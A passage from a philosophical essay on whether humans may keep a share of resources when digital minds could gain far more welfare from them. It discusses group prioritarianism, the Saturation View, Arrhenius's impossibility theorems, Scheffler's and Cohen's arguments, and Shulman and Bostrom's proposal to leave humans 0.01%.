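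But digital minds might not be a single group. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were 99 such kinds and each counted as a group, humans would get 1% under the logarithm instead of half. Conversely, if digital minds counted as one group and 199 human nations each counted separately, the nations would together get 99.5%. Hong says it isn't really in our power to put every new digital mind in its own group, since we would have to treat each one completely differently. That seems right about single minds, but a company that designs several very different kinds of mind might create several groups without trying.

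Hong doesn't think anyone can settle which groups count without already having some views about who should get what. He compares the problem to one in David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if the president had pressed the button, there would have been a war". For Lewis, such a statement is true if, of the possible worlds where the president presses the button, the ones most similar to ours have a war. We learn which similarities matter partly from which of these statements we believe. Likewise, Hong says, we know that the people with exactly as much welfare as Bob don't form a relevant group, because it would be absurd to give them priority for that reason.

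This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it makes the theory less useful in an argument with someone who accepts replacement. A totalist thinks it absurd to give humans priority merely because they are human, and can use Hong's own method to conclude that humans are not a relevant group.

### Keeping new groups from counting as improvements

If a theory applies a concave function to each group's welfare and adds the results, splitting a group raises the value of the outcome. Suppose a population has 1,000 units of welfare in total, and its members then start to oppress bald people slightly, leaving one group with 500 units and another with 490. With the square root, the value rises from about 32 to about 44, even though some people are worse off and nobody is better off. Hong rightly calls this ridiculous.

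Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations containing different groups are incomparable, so that oppressing bald people can't improve the world by creating a group. He admits that, on this principle, the oppression doesn't make the world worse either. A weak version would treat effects on groups as one consideration among several, so the welfare lost through oppression could make the world worse overall. But the extra welfare of digital minds could then make replacing humanity better overall, so Hong prefers the strong version.

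The strong version has an awkward result for the case Hong cares about most. It makes a future with only humans incomparable both with one in which humans share the world with digital minds and with one in which digital minds have replaced humanity. Hong explains in a footnote that he can still compare sharing with replacement, because humanity already exists and so belongs to the history of both futures. Sharing is better, at least with a suitable *g*.

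On this theory, replacement is worse only than sharing. So if a government's only options were to ban digital minds or to allow a kind that was certain to replace us, it would have no reason to choose the ban. Nor could the theory treat it as an improvement to create a single friendly digital mind that cures every human disease. This is the same problem as the empty life, but with a new group instead of a new person.

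Still, unlike a person-affecting view, Group Prioritarianism can imply that once digital minds exist, human extinction would be worse than human survival, even if nobody dies early and the digital minds are delighted.

### Neglecting the masses

Hong himself raises a further objection. In his example, one group is a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the other is an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the larger group or create one more royal, whose life would be merely okay. If the larger group is big enough and *g* is concave enough, the theory implies that creating the royal does more good, even though the theory was meant to help disadvantaged groups.

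Whether it happens depends on *g* again. Suppose the royals have 10,000 units of welfare in total, the masses have 10 billion, and the new royal would have 10. Doubling the welfare of the masses is much better if *g* is the square root or the logarithm, but creating the royal is better if *g* is −1 divided by welfare. If the masses would instead gain only a million units, creating the royal is about ten times as good under the logarithm, but not under the square root. Among these functions, the ones that reserve the most for humans also neglect the masses.

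Hong replies that we could either measure each group's welfare differently, so that a vast number of drab lives doesn't make a group count as well off, or accept the result. He says that always favouring the masses over the few might require us to give everything to insects, while always favouring the group with the happiest members might require us to give everything to digital minds. He thinks his theory is a reasonable middle ground, and remarks that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival".

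### Is this species partiality in disguise?

The formula doesn't favour humans, and nobody who simply wanted them to come out ahead would choose it. It uses the same *g* for both groups, and if humans were the more efficient group, it would require them to make sacrifices for digital minds. It might even require sacrifices for animals. Hong's example treats polar bears as a group, and if a thousand animal species counted as groups, the logarithm would give humans about 0.1% of the world's resources even without digital minds.

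But a theory can be impartial between groups without being impartial between individuals. Suppose humans have 10,000 units of welfare in total and digital minds have a million. If each group's total counts by its square root, one more unit for a human does as much good as ten more for a digital mind, even if the human is rich and the digital mind is close to misery. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off member of a disadvantaged group can be better than a large benefit to a worse-off outsider. Someone who wants impartiality between individuals will object to this as she would to open favouritism.

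Species partiality is more likely to enter through the choices the formula leaves open. These are how concave *g* is, whether digital minds are one group or many, whether animals count, and whether new groups are comparable with old ones. Hong says he decides the last question partly in the interests of humanity. If one makes every choice in favour of humans, the theory is partial even though the word "human" doesn't appear in it.

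### The value of variety

A different theory makes variety valuable without dividing anyone into groups. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) begins by comparing a world of very diverse and excellent lives with an equally large world of exact copies of the happiest person in the diverse one. Total welfare, average welfare and equality are higher in the world of copies, but many people think the diverse world is better. On the Saturation View, each new life or experience therefore adds less value as the number of similar ones grows.

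In a simple version, the welfare *x* of one type of experience contributes *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world. (The full theory also lets an experience contribute to similar types.) Suppose one type of blissful digital experience already has 9,999 units of welfare. Adding another 1,000 would raise that type's contribution from 0.9999 to about 0.99991, while a single unit of a type that doesn't yet exist would contribute 0.5. Filling the universe with copies of the most efficient mind is therefore far from ideal, and a few humans might add more value than a few billion further copies.

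This gives humans a place, but digital minds could still take it. A digital mind could have experiences just like a human's, and the types that Forethought describes depend on what an experience is like, not on whether a brain or a computer produces it. Digital copies of human lives could supply that part of the variety with fewer resources than humans would need.

The preferred version of the theory also adds up welfare almost exactly as totalism does until there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates, so in a world with only billions or trillions of minds it would favour super-beneficiaries nearly as much. It doesn't favour keeping the future human either. In replies to readers, also titled *The Saturation View*, the theory's author, the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that even a highly diverse future would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were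 inspired by human ones.

The theory has problems of its own. Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the diverse one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety, or who thinks art or nature has value apart from its effects on people, has already accepted this. A more serious problem, which Forethought acknowledges in its draft, is that each additional instance of similar suffering also matters less. The theory therefore implies that in a world that already contained enough agony, adding much more of it along with one barely happy life could be better than adding nothing.

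### Population size and small benefits

Variable-value views also give extra lives diminishing value, but based on the number of lives rather than their similarity. *Population Ethics* explains that these views are close to totalism for small populations and to averagism for large ones. A simple example divides total welfare by the number of individuals plus 1,000. With ten individuals, population size hardly affects the divisor, so the result depends mostly on total welfare. With a billion, the result is almost exactly the average.

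Variable-value views generally favour replacement, since it raises both the total and the average. They can even be worse for humans than totalism is. On this formula, 1,000 digital minds with a welfare of 100 each have a value of 50, and adding one happy human with a welfare of 1 lowers it to about 49.98. Hong concludes more generally that once there are enough happy digital minds, a variable-value view would count against allowing any more humans to exist, even if they used no resources. He thinks the view works better for measuring welfare within each group, where humans would not bring down the digital minds' average.

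Philosophers devised variable-value views to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but these views may not resist the argument for adding digital minds and then levelling. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson assume that adding people with lives worth living is an improvement in at least one very undemanding case. They find that two leading variable-value views then become nearly totalist, given plausible figures for the number and welfare of people across history.

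The simple formula shows roughly why. Suppose 100 billion people have ever lived, and we think it would be good to add someone with one per cent of their average welfare. The constant then has to be at least 9.9 trillion instead of 1,000. With a constant that large, the formula behaves much like totalism until there are trillions of individuals.

Another approach limits the adding up of small benefits. Many people think that no number of mild pleasures could justify letting someone die. A digital mind that would enjoy an extra minute of music has a trivial claim compared with a starving woman's, and on this approach a trillion such claims would not outweigh hers. This blocks the levelling in the earlier example, where each digital mind gained only 2 units of welfare. It would also protect humans from large numbers of tiny minds.

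A limit on adding up different beings' interests does not protect humans from digital minds with serious claims. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* distinguishes a single being whose interests outweigh a human's from many beings whose interests do so together. The limit is irrelevant to a single giant mind that would gain more than the human would lose. It also doesn't help when the same money could keep either one human or 100 digital minds alive for a year, because each digital mind has as much at stake as the human.

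A series of small steps creates a further problem. Most people would let the best-off person become slightly worse off if this raised many much worse-off people to the same level. If we repeat this often enough, with more people each time, everyone ends up at a low level. Anyone who rejects that outcome has to say which step was wrong, although each looks reasonable by itself.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

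The impossibility theorems mentioned earlier show that no theory of value can avoid all such problems. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, argued that any welfarist axiology that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive implications. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no axiology can satisfy all of a set of weaker and more compelling conditions. The proof compares five worlds. In the outline below, "terrible" lives are lives full of suffering.

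| World | Who lives in it | Why it is at least as good as the next world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone has a welfare of 1 or 2 | Non-Elitism: lowering the best-off slightly is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level |
| 2 | Some people have excellent lives, and very many have a welfare of 1 | Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of terrible lives, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them |
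| 3 | The same people have excellent lives, and some others have terrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority: raising enough people from barely good to excellent lives makes up for a slight loss to one person |
| 4 | Fewer people have excellent lives, and the others have a welfare of 3 | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives at 3 |
| 5 | Everyone has a welfare of 3 | (Last world) |

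The step from world 4 to world 5 follows from General Non-Extreme Priority and Weak Quality Addition. The second condition says, roughly, that adding enough excellent lives can be at least as good as adding some terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones. By transitivity, world 1 is at least as good as world 5. But Arrhenius chooses the numbers so that these two worlds are the same size and everyone in world 5 is better off than everyone in world 1. The remaining condition, Egalitarian Dominance, therefore implies that world 5 is better, which is a contradiction.

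Every axiology must violate at least one of these conditions or some assumption behind the proof. Totalism violates Weak Quality Addition. It ranks a population of 1,000 people in agony with a welfare of −100 and 300,000 people with a welfare of 1 above a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100, because the first population's total welfare is 200,000 and the second's is 100,000. Averagism violates Weak Non-Sadism. If 1,000 people have a welfare of 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding 10,000 people at 1 lowers it to 10, so averagism ranks adding the person in agony as better. According to Forethought's draft, the Saturation View violates General Non-Extreme Priority, because no fixed benefit adds much value once the world is close to the highest possible value.

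Giving up transitivity helps less than it seems to. Arrhenius reports that similar theorems about what we ought to choose hold without assuming transitivity. They lead to a dilemma in which every available action is wrong. One can also deny that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a barely good one, and hold that excellent lives outrank any number of barely good ones. This doesn't favor humans, because digital minds could have excellent lives too.

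The theorem therefore weakens a simple reductio. If every axiology has some implication that is very hard to believe, having one cannot be enough to refute an axiology, or they would all be false. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, takes a similar position. The twenty-nine philosophers and economists hold that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not sufficient reason to call a theory inadequate, though they neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself. They quote Parfit's late remark that we cannot reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

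This doesn't make every implausible implication acceptable. If a theory implied that torturing people for fun improved the world, its defender could hardly excuse this by pointing out that other theories have problems too. Someone may reasonably find human dispossession harder to believe than the implications of a rival theory. The theorem can't show that she is mistaken, but it does mean she has to say which rival she has in mind. Arrhenius himself thinks the theorem seems to show that no moral theory can be justified. Zuber and colleagues deny that the wide reach of the Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

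Egalitarian Dominance is perhaps the least controversial of the five conditions, and it supports replacement even on its own. Under this condition, one population is better than another of the same size if its members are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, other things being equal. So 8 billion equally blissful digital minds would be better than 8 billion contented humans. The strong person-affecting view and Hong's theory avoid this conclusion only by making the two populations incomparable, which violates the condition.

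Someone could also say that other things are not equal, because the loss of humanity is bad in itself, but this means giving up welfarism. People who keep both welfarism and Egalitarian Dominance have to accept that the world of digital minds would be better, but they can still deny that humans must bring it about or give up what they have.

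## Can humans keep a share that digital minds would use better?

A person can accept that digital minds would get more welfare from almost everything humans have and still deny that humans must end up with nothing. She might think that people are permitted to keep some of what they have, and that others are forbidden to take it. She might think humanity is worth preserving even if something better could replace it. Or she might hope the future will be so rich that a tiny share would give every human a very good life.

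### What people may keep for themselves

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. Without it, a novelist would have to stop writing whenever her time could do slightly more good elsewhere. He rejects a simpler permission that would let people do anything at all for half of their time and require them to do what is best for the other half. This would divide each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist.

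Scheffler's prerogative instead compares what an agent would give up with the good she could do. If her multiplier is *M*, she may decline a sacrifice of size *c* unless making it would improve the outcome by more than *M* × *c*. Scheffler doesn't say how large *M* should be.

In the earlier example, $10,000 could keep either one human or 100 digital minds alive and content for a year. If the human gives up the money, she loses 1 unit of welfare and the outcome improves by 99. With a multiplier of 10, she has to give it up and starve. With a multiplier of 1,000, she may keep it until hardware becomes cheap enough for the same money to support more than 1,001 digital minds. No fixed multiplier protects a human's share once digital minds are efficient enough, and the same is true of the weights that Catalini and colleagues put on AI welfare.

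A limit on sacrifice would be safer. In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require, however much others would gain. If dying is one of them, the woman may keep her $10,000, though perhaps not the money for her holidays. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, objects to Scheffler's prerogative and offers one that doesn't make the required sacrifice proportional to the good it does. Something like this seems necessary here. But a limit that protects people from the claims of digital minds would also protect rich people from the claims of starving humans, unless someone can explain why it should apply only to digital minds.

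### What others may not take

Permission to keep something does not forbid others to take it. On Scheffler's theory it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, so although the woman may keep her $10,000, a burglar who gave it to the 100 digital minds would do nothing wrong. Forbidding the burglary requires what Scheffler calls an agent-centred restriction, a rule against certain acts even when they would have the best results. Nozick's side constraints are restrictions of this kind.

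Scheffler thinks restrictions are much harder to justify than prerogatives. A typical restriction forbids murdering one person to stop somebody else from murdering five. He argues that the common explanation, that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm, merely restates what needs explaining. The same puzzle arises for property. Suppose an official could stop a gang from seizing five farms by seizing a sixth farm herself. A restriction on taking forbids her to do so even though more people will lose their farms if she refrains, which is odd if what matters is that people keep their farms.

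The puzzle doesn't show that there are no restrictions, since most people are surer that the murder is wrong than of any theory about why. But anyone who uses a restriction to rule out dispossession is relying on a conviction about cases, much as Nozick does with the monster, and this won't persuade a utilitarian who is already prepared to reject such convictions.

Even if we accept both the prerogative and the restriction, they mainly protect living people and what those people already own. They don't prevent humans from losing property by selling it. If competition from digital workers pushed wages below the human cost of living, a farmer might sell his land field by field to buy food, and nobody would have taken anything from him. The two principles also don't settle who should get public money. In the basic-income case, humans don't yet own the payments that digital minds also claim.

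Most of the resources at stake may belong to nobody. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the solar system, are in outer space, so existing property arrangements don't offer a stable framework. If humans kept only what they hold now, they would have the Earth while others divided the rest. That division might be perfectly fair, but a society with access to space could soon far outgrow one without it and leave the smaller society powerless in a conflict.

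Future humans do not yet hold anything. Parents may use their prerogative to have children and leave them a house, and a restriction would forbid others from taking it. But neither the prerogative nor the restriction gives anyone a reason to have children, so both are compatible with digital minds peacefully replacing humans.

### Preserving what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason that does apply to replacement. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. This bias has little to do with conservative politics, and Cohen was a Marxist. He argues against the idea that a valuable thing matters only for the amount of value in it, and that we should therefore exchange it whenever we can get more value.

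Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its uniquely rare material to make a more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should have kept the *David*. Someone who would happily make the exchange treats the statue as a mere container for beauty.

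Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, like the *David*, or because of its relation to us, as a bride values her wedding dress. He thinks both apply to humans. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he says that we have reason to preserve humans because they have a certain form of value, and a further reason because "they are us". He had genetic enhancement in mind, but replacing humans with digital minds seems a clearer case of exchanging something valuable for something better.

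It is hard to say what replacement destroys. If everyone now alive lives out a full life, no existing person is lost. Pugh and colleagues note that future humans don't exist yet, so it is unclear how a reason to preserve existing things could extend to them, unless humanity is itself an existing thing. Cohen's argument counts against peaceful replacement only if humanity resembles his favourite example, All Souls College, which has outlived many generations of its members. The comparison is plausible, because people speak of preserving a language or an orchestra in the same sense, and few would say that nothing is lost when the last speaker of a language dies peacefully at ninety.

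In his later *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by starting from our attachments. He argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from things we already value and want to sustain, rather than from a duty to promote the good. He calls them reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. Someone who loves humanity has reason to want it to continue, as does someone who values a tradition that needs people to carry it on, such as mathematics or the blues.

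Digital successors might satisfy some of these attachments. For Scheffler, humanity survives if human beings with familiar causal ties to earlier human beings continue to exist. In a blog post about this work, Crocker (2021) wonders whether Scheffler distinguishes enough between successors and biological descendants. A mathematician who hopes that someone will finish her proof might be satisfied if a digital mind finished it, but a man who hopes for great-grandchildren probably wouldn't be satisfied with digital minds. Scheffler's reasons therefore count against replacement only to the extent that people are attached to human beings and not just to what human beings do.

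Attachments may also fade. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on the pain of severing our attachments to them. This explains why we shouldn't throw away a widow's letters, but it gives us a reason to preserve humanity only while there are people who would be hurt by its end. If the last humans didn't mind, as Shiller's volunteers might not, that reason would no longer apply.

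### How much of humanity must remain?

Cohen doesn't say how strong his bias is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to weigh the truth he finds in conservatism against other truths that conflict with it. But the dispute about dispossession is mostly about how much weight the bias should have. It is easier to justify keeping a fine statue when its replacement would be only somewhat better than to justify keeping resources from which digital minds might get hundreds or thousands of times as much welfare as we do. Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can defeat the bias, though we should still regret what we lose.

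An undated blog post, *Against Conservatism About Value*, asks whether replacing a valuable thing is bad only at that moment or for as long as the thing would have lasted. Suppose replacing humanity would add 10 units of value every year. If the loss of humanity counts once, as a loss of 1,000 units, the gains outweigh it after a century. If it counts as a loss of 20 units for every year humanity would have survived, replacement makes things worse throughout that time. Conservatives need the second answer to resist replacement in the long run, but it has the strange implication that losing a wooden bowl that would have lasted a thousand years is bad for a thousand years, even if nobody remembered the bowl after ten.

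Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating properties such as historical significance as valuable in themselves. A consequentialist who did this for humanity would give up welfarism but could count humanity's long history in its favour. The value of that history would still be summed with everything else of value, so enough digital welfare could outweigh it.

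Even a strong reason to preserve humanity is not a reason to preserve its present size or wealth. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not necessarily to stay exactly as it is, and Pugh and colleagues observe that the college has acquired plumbing and electricity without losing that identity. For most of its existence humanity had at most a few million members, so a population of that size would presumably still be humanity. Sustaining all the languages, religions and cities that people also want to keep would probably take more people, perhaps hundreds of millions. Either way, humans would need only a tiny share of what might be available in space.

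Replacing humans over twenty generations would still leave no humans, so the slow pace would not make it acceptable. The college also changed slowly, but Pugh and colleagues argue that a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would be out of place however long it took to build.

According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen also held that justice always trumps the conservative bias. So once digital minds exist, if justice supports their claim to an equal share of public funds, the wish to preserve humanity as it is must give way. Because digital minds that nobody has created can't complain of injustice, Cohen's argument is stronger against replacement than against crowding out. It therefore complements prerogatives and restrictions, which protect living people's holdings but have no bearing on whether there should be later generations.

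### Do existing digital minds gain the same protection?

Once someone has created a digital mind, it too is an existing thing of value. Whether it gains the protection humans have depends on why we should preserve valuable things. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three accounts of why we should.

On Cohen's account, we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, including a digital mind from the moment it starts running. Nebel objects that the account always favours whatever exists now. If All Souls College had just turned itself into a Christian rock record label, we would have a reason to keep it that way and no conservative reason to change it back. Similarly, if digital minds had replaced humanity last week and someone found a store of frozen human embryos, Cohen's account would favour leaving the world to the digital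 minds.

On Scheffler's account, we have reason to preserve valuable things that *we* value, and valuing something requires being attached to it. This can favour humans, because we are attached to one another and may not be attached to digital minds. But it gives digital minds a reason to preserve humanity only if they value us, and we would most need protection in a world run by minds that didn't care about us.

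Nebel's own view is that we should preserve a thing that matters for its own sake when and because continuing to exist is good *for it*. A living woman benefits from living longer, but her possible replacement doesn't benefit from being created, on the widely held view that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. This protects every living person and existing digital mind, but it protects future humans only if humanity as a whole can fare well or badly. Nebel is inclined to think that many things besides people can, including friendships and works of art, but doesn't insist on it.

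Two of these accounts therefore protect existing digital minds directly, and Scheffler's does so as soon as anyone becomes attached to them. This could be demanding, because Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" digital minds very often and run more productive ones on the same hardware. If it would be wrong to replace a contented human with a better mind, it is hard to see why it would be all right to replace a contented digital mind with a newer version. Conservatives would also have reason not to switch off existing digital minds to make room for more humans. Cohen's argument can help humans before digital minds exist, but it doesn't settle how the two should divide resources afterwards.

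### One ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we may not have to choose between humans and digital minds, because a very unequal division could be almost ideal for both. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a totalist, C is about 99.99% as good as B. If more resources mean proportionally more digital minds, each with an equally good life, then giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources loses a ten-thousandth of the welfare. The humans' welfare makes up for a little of that loss.

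Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human standpoint, C, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, may be more than 90% as desirable as A, which gives humans everything. They assume that digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. Without that growth, C would be a catastrophe for humans. If today's resources could give every human $10,000 a year, a 0.01% share would give each of them $1.

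*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they get from growth to 90%. Presumably Shulman and Bostrom think extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich. The table shows this calculation for two invented measures of human welfare. On one, welfare levels off as income rises, and an income of $10,000 gives half the maximum. On the other, every tenfold increase in income above $1,000 adds the same amount of welfare, without limit.

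| Growth in total resources | Income per human under A | Income per human under C | Value of C compared with A if welfare levels off | Value of C compared with A if each tenfold increase adds the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $1 | Humans starve | Humans starve |
| 10,000-fold | $100 million | $10,000 | 50% | 20% |
| Millionfold | $10 billion | $1 million | 99% | 43% |
| Billionfold | $10 trillion | $1 billion | Over 99.99% | 60% |

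If human welfare levels off, 90,000-fold growth in resources is roughly enough to make C 90% as good as A. On the other measure, resources would have to grow by a factor of 10³⁹. The 90% figure therefore depends on human welfare coming close to a maximum, since diminishing returns alone don't support it. The commentary points out that Bostrom once suggested a rich civilization might find new, resource-intensive ways for humans to live extremely well. He said only that this might happen, so he isn't contradicting himself, but the possibility is a reason to doubt the 90% figure.

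People may also care about more than income. Under C, humans would be very rich but own almost nothing compared with everyone else. Someone who wants humanity to keep deciding its own future might think C is much less than 90% as good as A, even with an income of a billion dollars a year.

Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum shares, which they consider progressively harder to defend. The first is that everyone should at least get a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone might also get a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which adds up to 0.0008% for 8 billion people. The third is that humanity as a whole might control a significant fraction, such as 10%. On a totalist view, this 10% share would lose 10% of the possible welfare, a thousand times as much as C would.

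They also note that under totalism, welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs. Totalists could therefore use faraway galaxies in the distant future and leave nearby resources to people who want them now. Hong also gives humans a small percentage in some cases, but he derives it from a theory of what is best. Shulman and Bostrom want people who disagree about what is best to be able to accept the same division.

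### The argument from moral uncertainty

Someone who doesn't know which moral view is right has a reason to choose C as a hedge. Suppose she is 60% confident in totalism and 40% confident in a view that puts humans first. If the best policy under each view scores 100 and the worst scores 0, A's expected score is 40 and B's is 60. C scores 99.99 under totalism and 90 under the other view, so its expected score is about 96. She should prefer B only if she is more than 99.98% confident in totalism, and A only if she is more than about 91% confident in the view that puts humans first.

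However, this gives both views the same scale, and a totalist may object that her theory has far more at stake. Suppose the future could contain 10²⁰ digital minds, each with a life as good as a human's. C then gives up 10¹⁶ of these lives to provide for 8 billion humans. If one compares the theories by the number of lives at stake, even 1% confidence in totalism gives B an expected advantage of a hundred trillion lives, and the interests of 8 billion people hardly matter.

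Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty would have us spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if we thought this probably wasn't the best use of resources. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, even if we think spending everything on super-beneficiaries is probably best. Their preference seems sensible, since otherwise we would always follow whichever theory posits the largest numbers, however improbable it was. But someone already convinced that humans should give everything to digital minds could say that their preference simply assumes the moderate answer.

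Besides uncertainty, Shulman and Bostrom cite respect for the variety of moral views, strategic considerations and political realism as reasons for C. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely way to reach a very good future. Even people who are certain that their opponents are wrong can prefer a nearly ideal outcome to a 50% chance of losing everything.

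A compromise should also include measures to prevent terrible lives, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating digital minds that suffer more than any human could, and that avoiding such suffering is extremely important on many moral views, including total utilitarianism.

### Is there time to agree?

A bargain of this kind is easiest to make before digital minds become powerful. *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad's survey of 67 experts in February and March 2025, gives some idea of the timing. The median estimates were a 20% probability that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

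The 7.5% median estimate for super-beneficiaries assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Experts estimated how much of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first one was created, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's welfare capacity. The mean was 23.1%, because some experts expected a large share. Sceptics thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, or doubted that welfare would grow in proportion to computing power. Some found the comparison between minds meaningless. Others argued that faster hardware could give a mind far more experience per year, or that some people, such as utilitarians, might create such minds on purpose.

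These figures, including the 7.5% median, are estimates of a share of welfare, not of the probability that super-beneficiaries will exist. The question also concerned each mind's *capacity* for welfare, not how efficiently it turns resources into welfare. A million copies that had ordinary human capacities but needed few resources wouldn't count, although they could be super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. The median expert thought that digital minds' collective capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, so a conflict over resources might arise soon even if no single mind has a superhuman capacity for welfare.

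Caviola and Saad warn that their sample of experts probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The experts expected the public to underestimate how much welfare digital minds can have, and to give only limited support to full civil rights for them. If the experts are right about the public, the more immediate danger may be policy A, and digital minds would be the ones who need a compromise.

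### Keeping the bargain afterwards

C may look attractive before digital minds exist but lose its justification once they do. Humans would then hold resources that could support 10¹⁶ good lives in the example above, and the digital minds would have promised nothing, because others made the agreement before the digital minds existed. A utilitarian among them would see no reason to honour it except the consequences of breaking it. Even Scheffler's theory, which usually lets people keep their promises, doesn't require them to when breaking a promise would make the outcome better.

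Humans might appeal to the power they had when they made the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some contractarian theories, which base morality on mutually beneficial agreement, would give humans a large share if humans were much more powerful than digital minds. But on such a theory the human share should shrink as digital minds become stronger, so humans would lose this protection once they could no longer defend themselves.

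Humans would also find it very hard in practice to keep their share. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and expropriations might happen as often in digital time as they have in human time. If digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than humans, an 80-year human life would span 80,000 years of their history. If one upheaval happened per century of that history, a human would have to keep her property through 800 of them. One safeguard they discuss is an AI system built to enforce a treaty permanently, but both parties would have to be able to check that it had no hidden loyalties.

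To judge whether the bargain would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept similar arrangements among beings that aren't digital. They compare humans to minorities whom many people are willing to support at considerable expense, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison helps to show that unequal spending can be permissible. But we support disabled people because of their needs, whereas humans under C would have far more than they need. With 10²⁰ digital minds, each human would have over a million times as much as each digital mind.

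Suppose the first settlers on an island let others join them on condition that the settlers' descendants receive a ten-thousandth of the island's income forever. This may seem a harmless privilege if the newcomers' children are comfortable, but if those children are hungry, most people would say that the descendants should give up some of their share. C is likewise easier to defend if every digital mind is already doing well, but a totalist would always prefer to use the money to create more of them.

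### Can their creators design digital minds to agree?

The bargain would be much more stable if digital minds wanted humans to keep their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who are motivated to uphold it and to pass this motivation on to the minds they design. The worry is that this would be manipulation. Parents teach their children to respect their elders, but many people would object to parents engineering a child's genes to guarantee that respect.

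Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Human parents can leave their child's inclinations to nature, whereas programmers may have no such default and have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted one, and sacrifice too much out of guilt. Designers might avoid this by making a digital mind more unified, or by adding a mild concern for humans that didn't interfere with the rest of its life.

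This is a good reply to the charge that designing preferences is always wrong, but it doesn't show that the resulting consent makes the bargain fair. The same method could produce minds that consented to getting nothing, or humans who were content to be dispossessed. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that informed consent doesn't reliably protect AI systems' interests when someone has engineered that consent, and that we should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its creation. So we have to decide whether an arrangement is fair before designing anyone to accept it.

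Designed preferences could still change how much welfare the arrangement produces. If getting what one wants is good for one, digital minds who want humans to flourish benefit when humans do. If this raised every digital mind's welfare by 0.02%, C would contain more welfare than B, because the gain would exceed the 0.01% that digital minds gave up. Totalism would then favour leaving humans their share, without appealing to uncertainty or compromise. A totalist designer might prefer to give digital minds a desire that took even fewer resources to satisfy, but once digital minds had this one, taking everything from humans would no longer be best.

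### Does the compromise answer the reductio?

Unless digital minds have such preferences, totalism still ranks B above C. It implies that the world would be better if humans lost their last ten-thousandth, and under utilitarianism we ought to take that share if we can do so without bad side effects. A critic who is certain that taking it would be wrong disagrees with the theory as much as before. Shulman and Bostrom defend the arrangement only as a practical compromise, "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory".

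The compromise does make it less dangerous to be wrong. A totalist who agrees to C loses only a small percentage of what she values, so people who reject totalism have less to fear from those who accept it. That gives them a reason to cooperate with totalists, but it doesn't show that totalism is true.

It can also help critics identify what they object to. Under C, digital minds get nearly everything and every human is rich. Critics who no longer find this outrageous were probably objecting to human destitution, and a limit on the sacrifices morality can require could meet that objection. Those who still object care about humanity's place in the world, which no income would restore.

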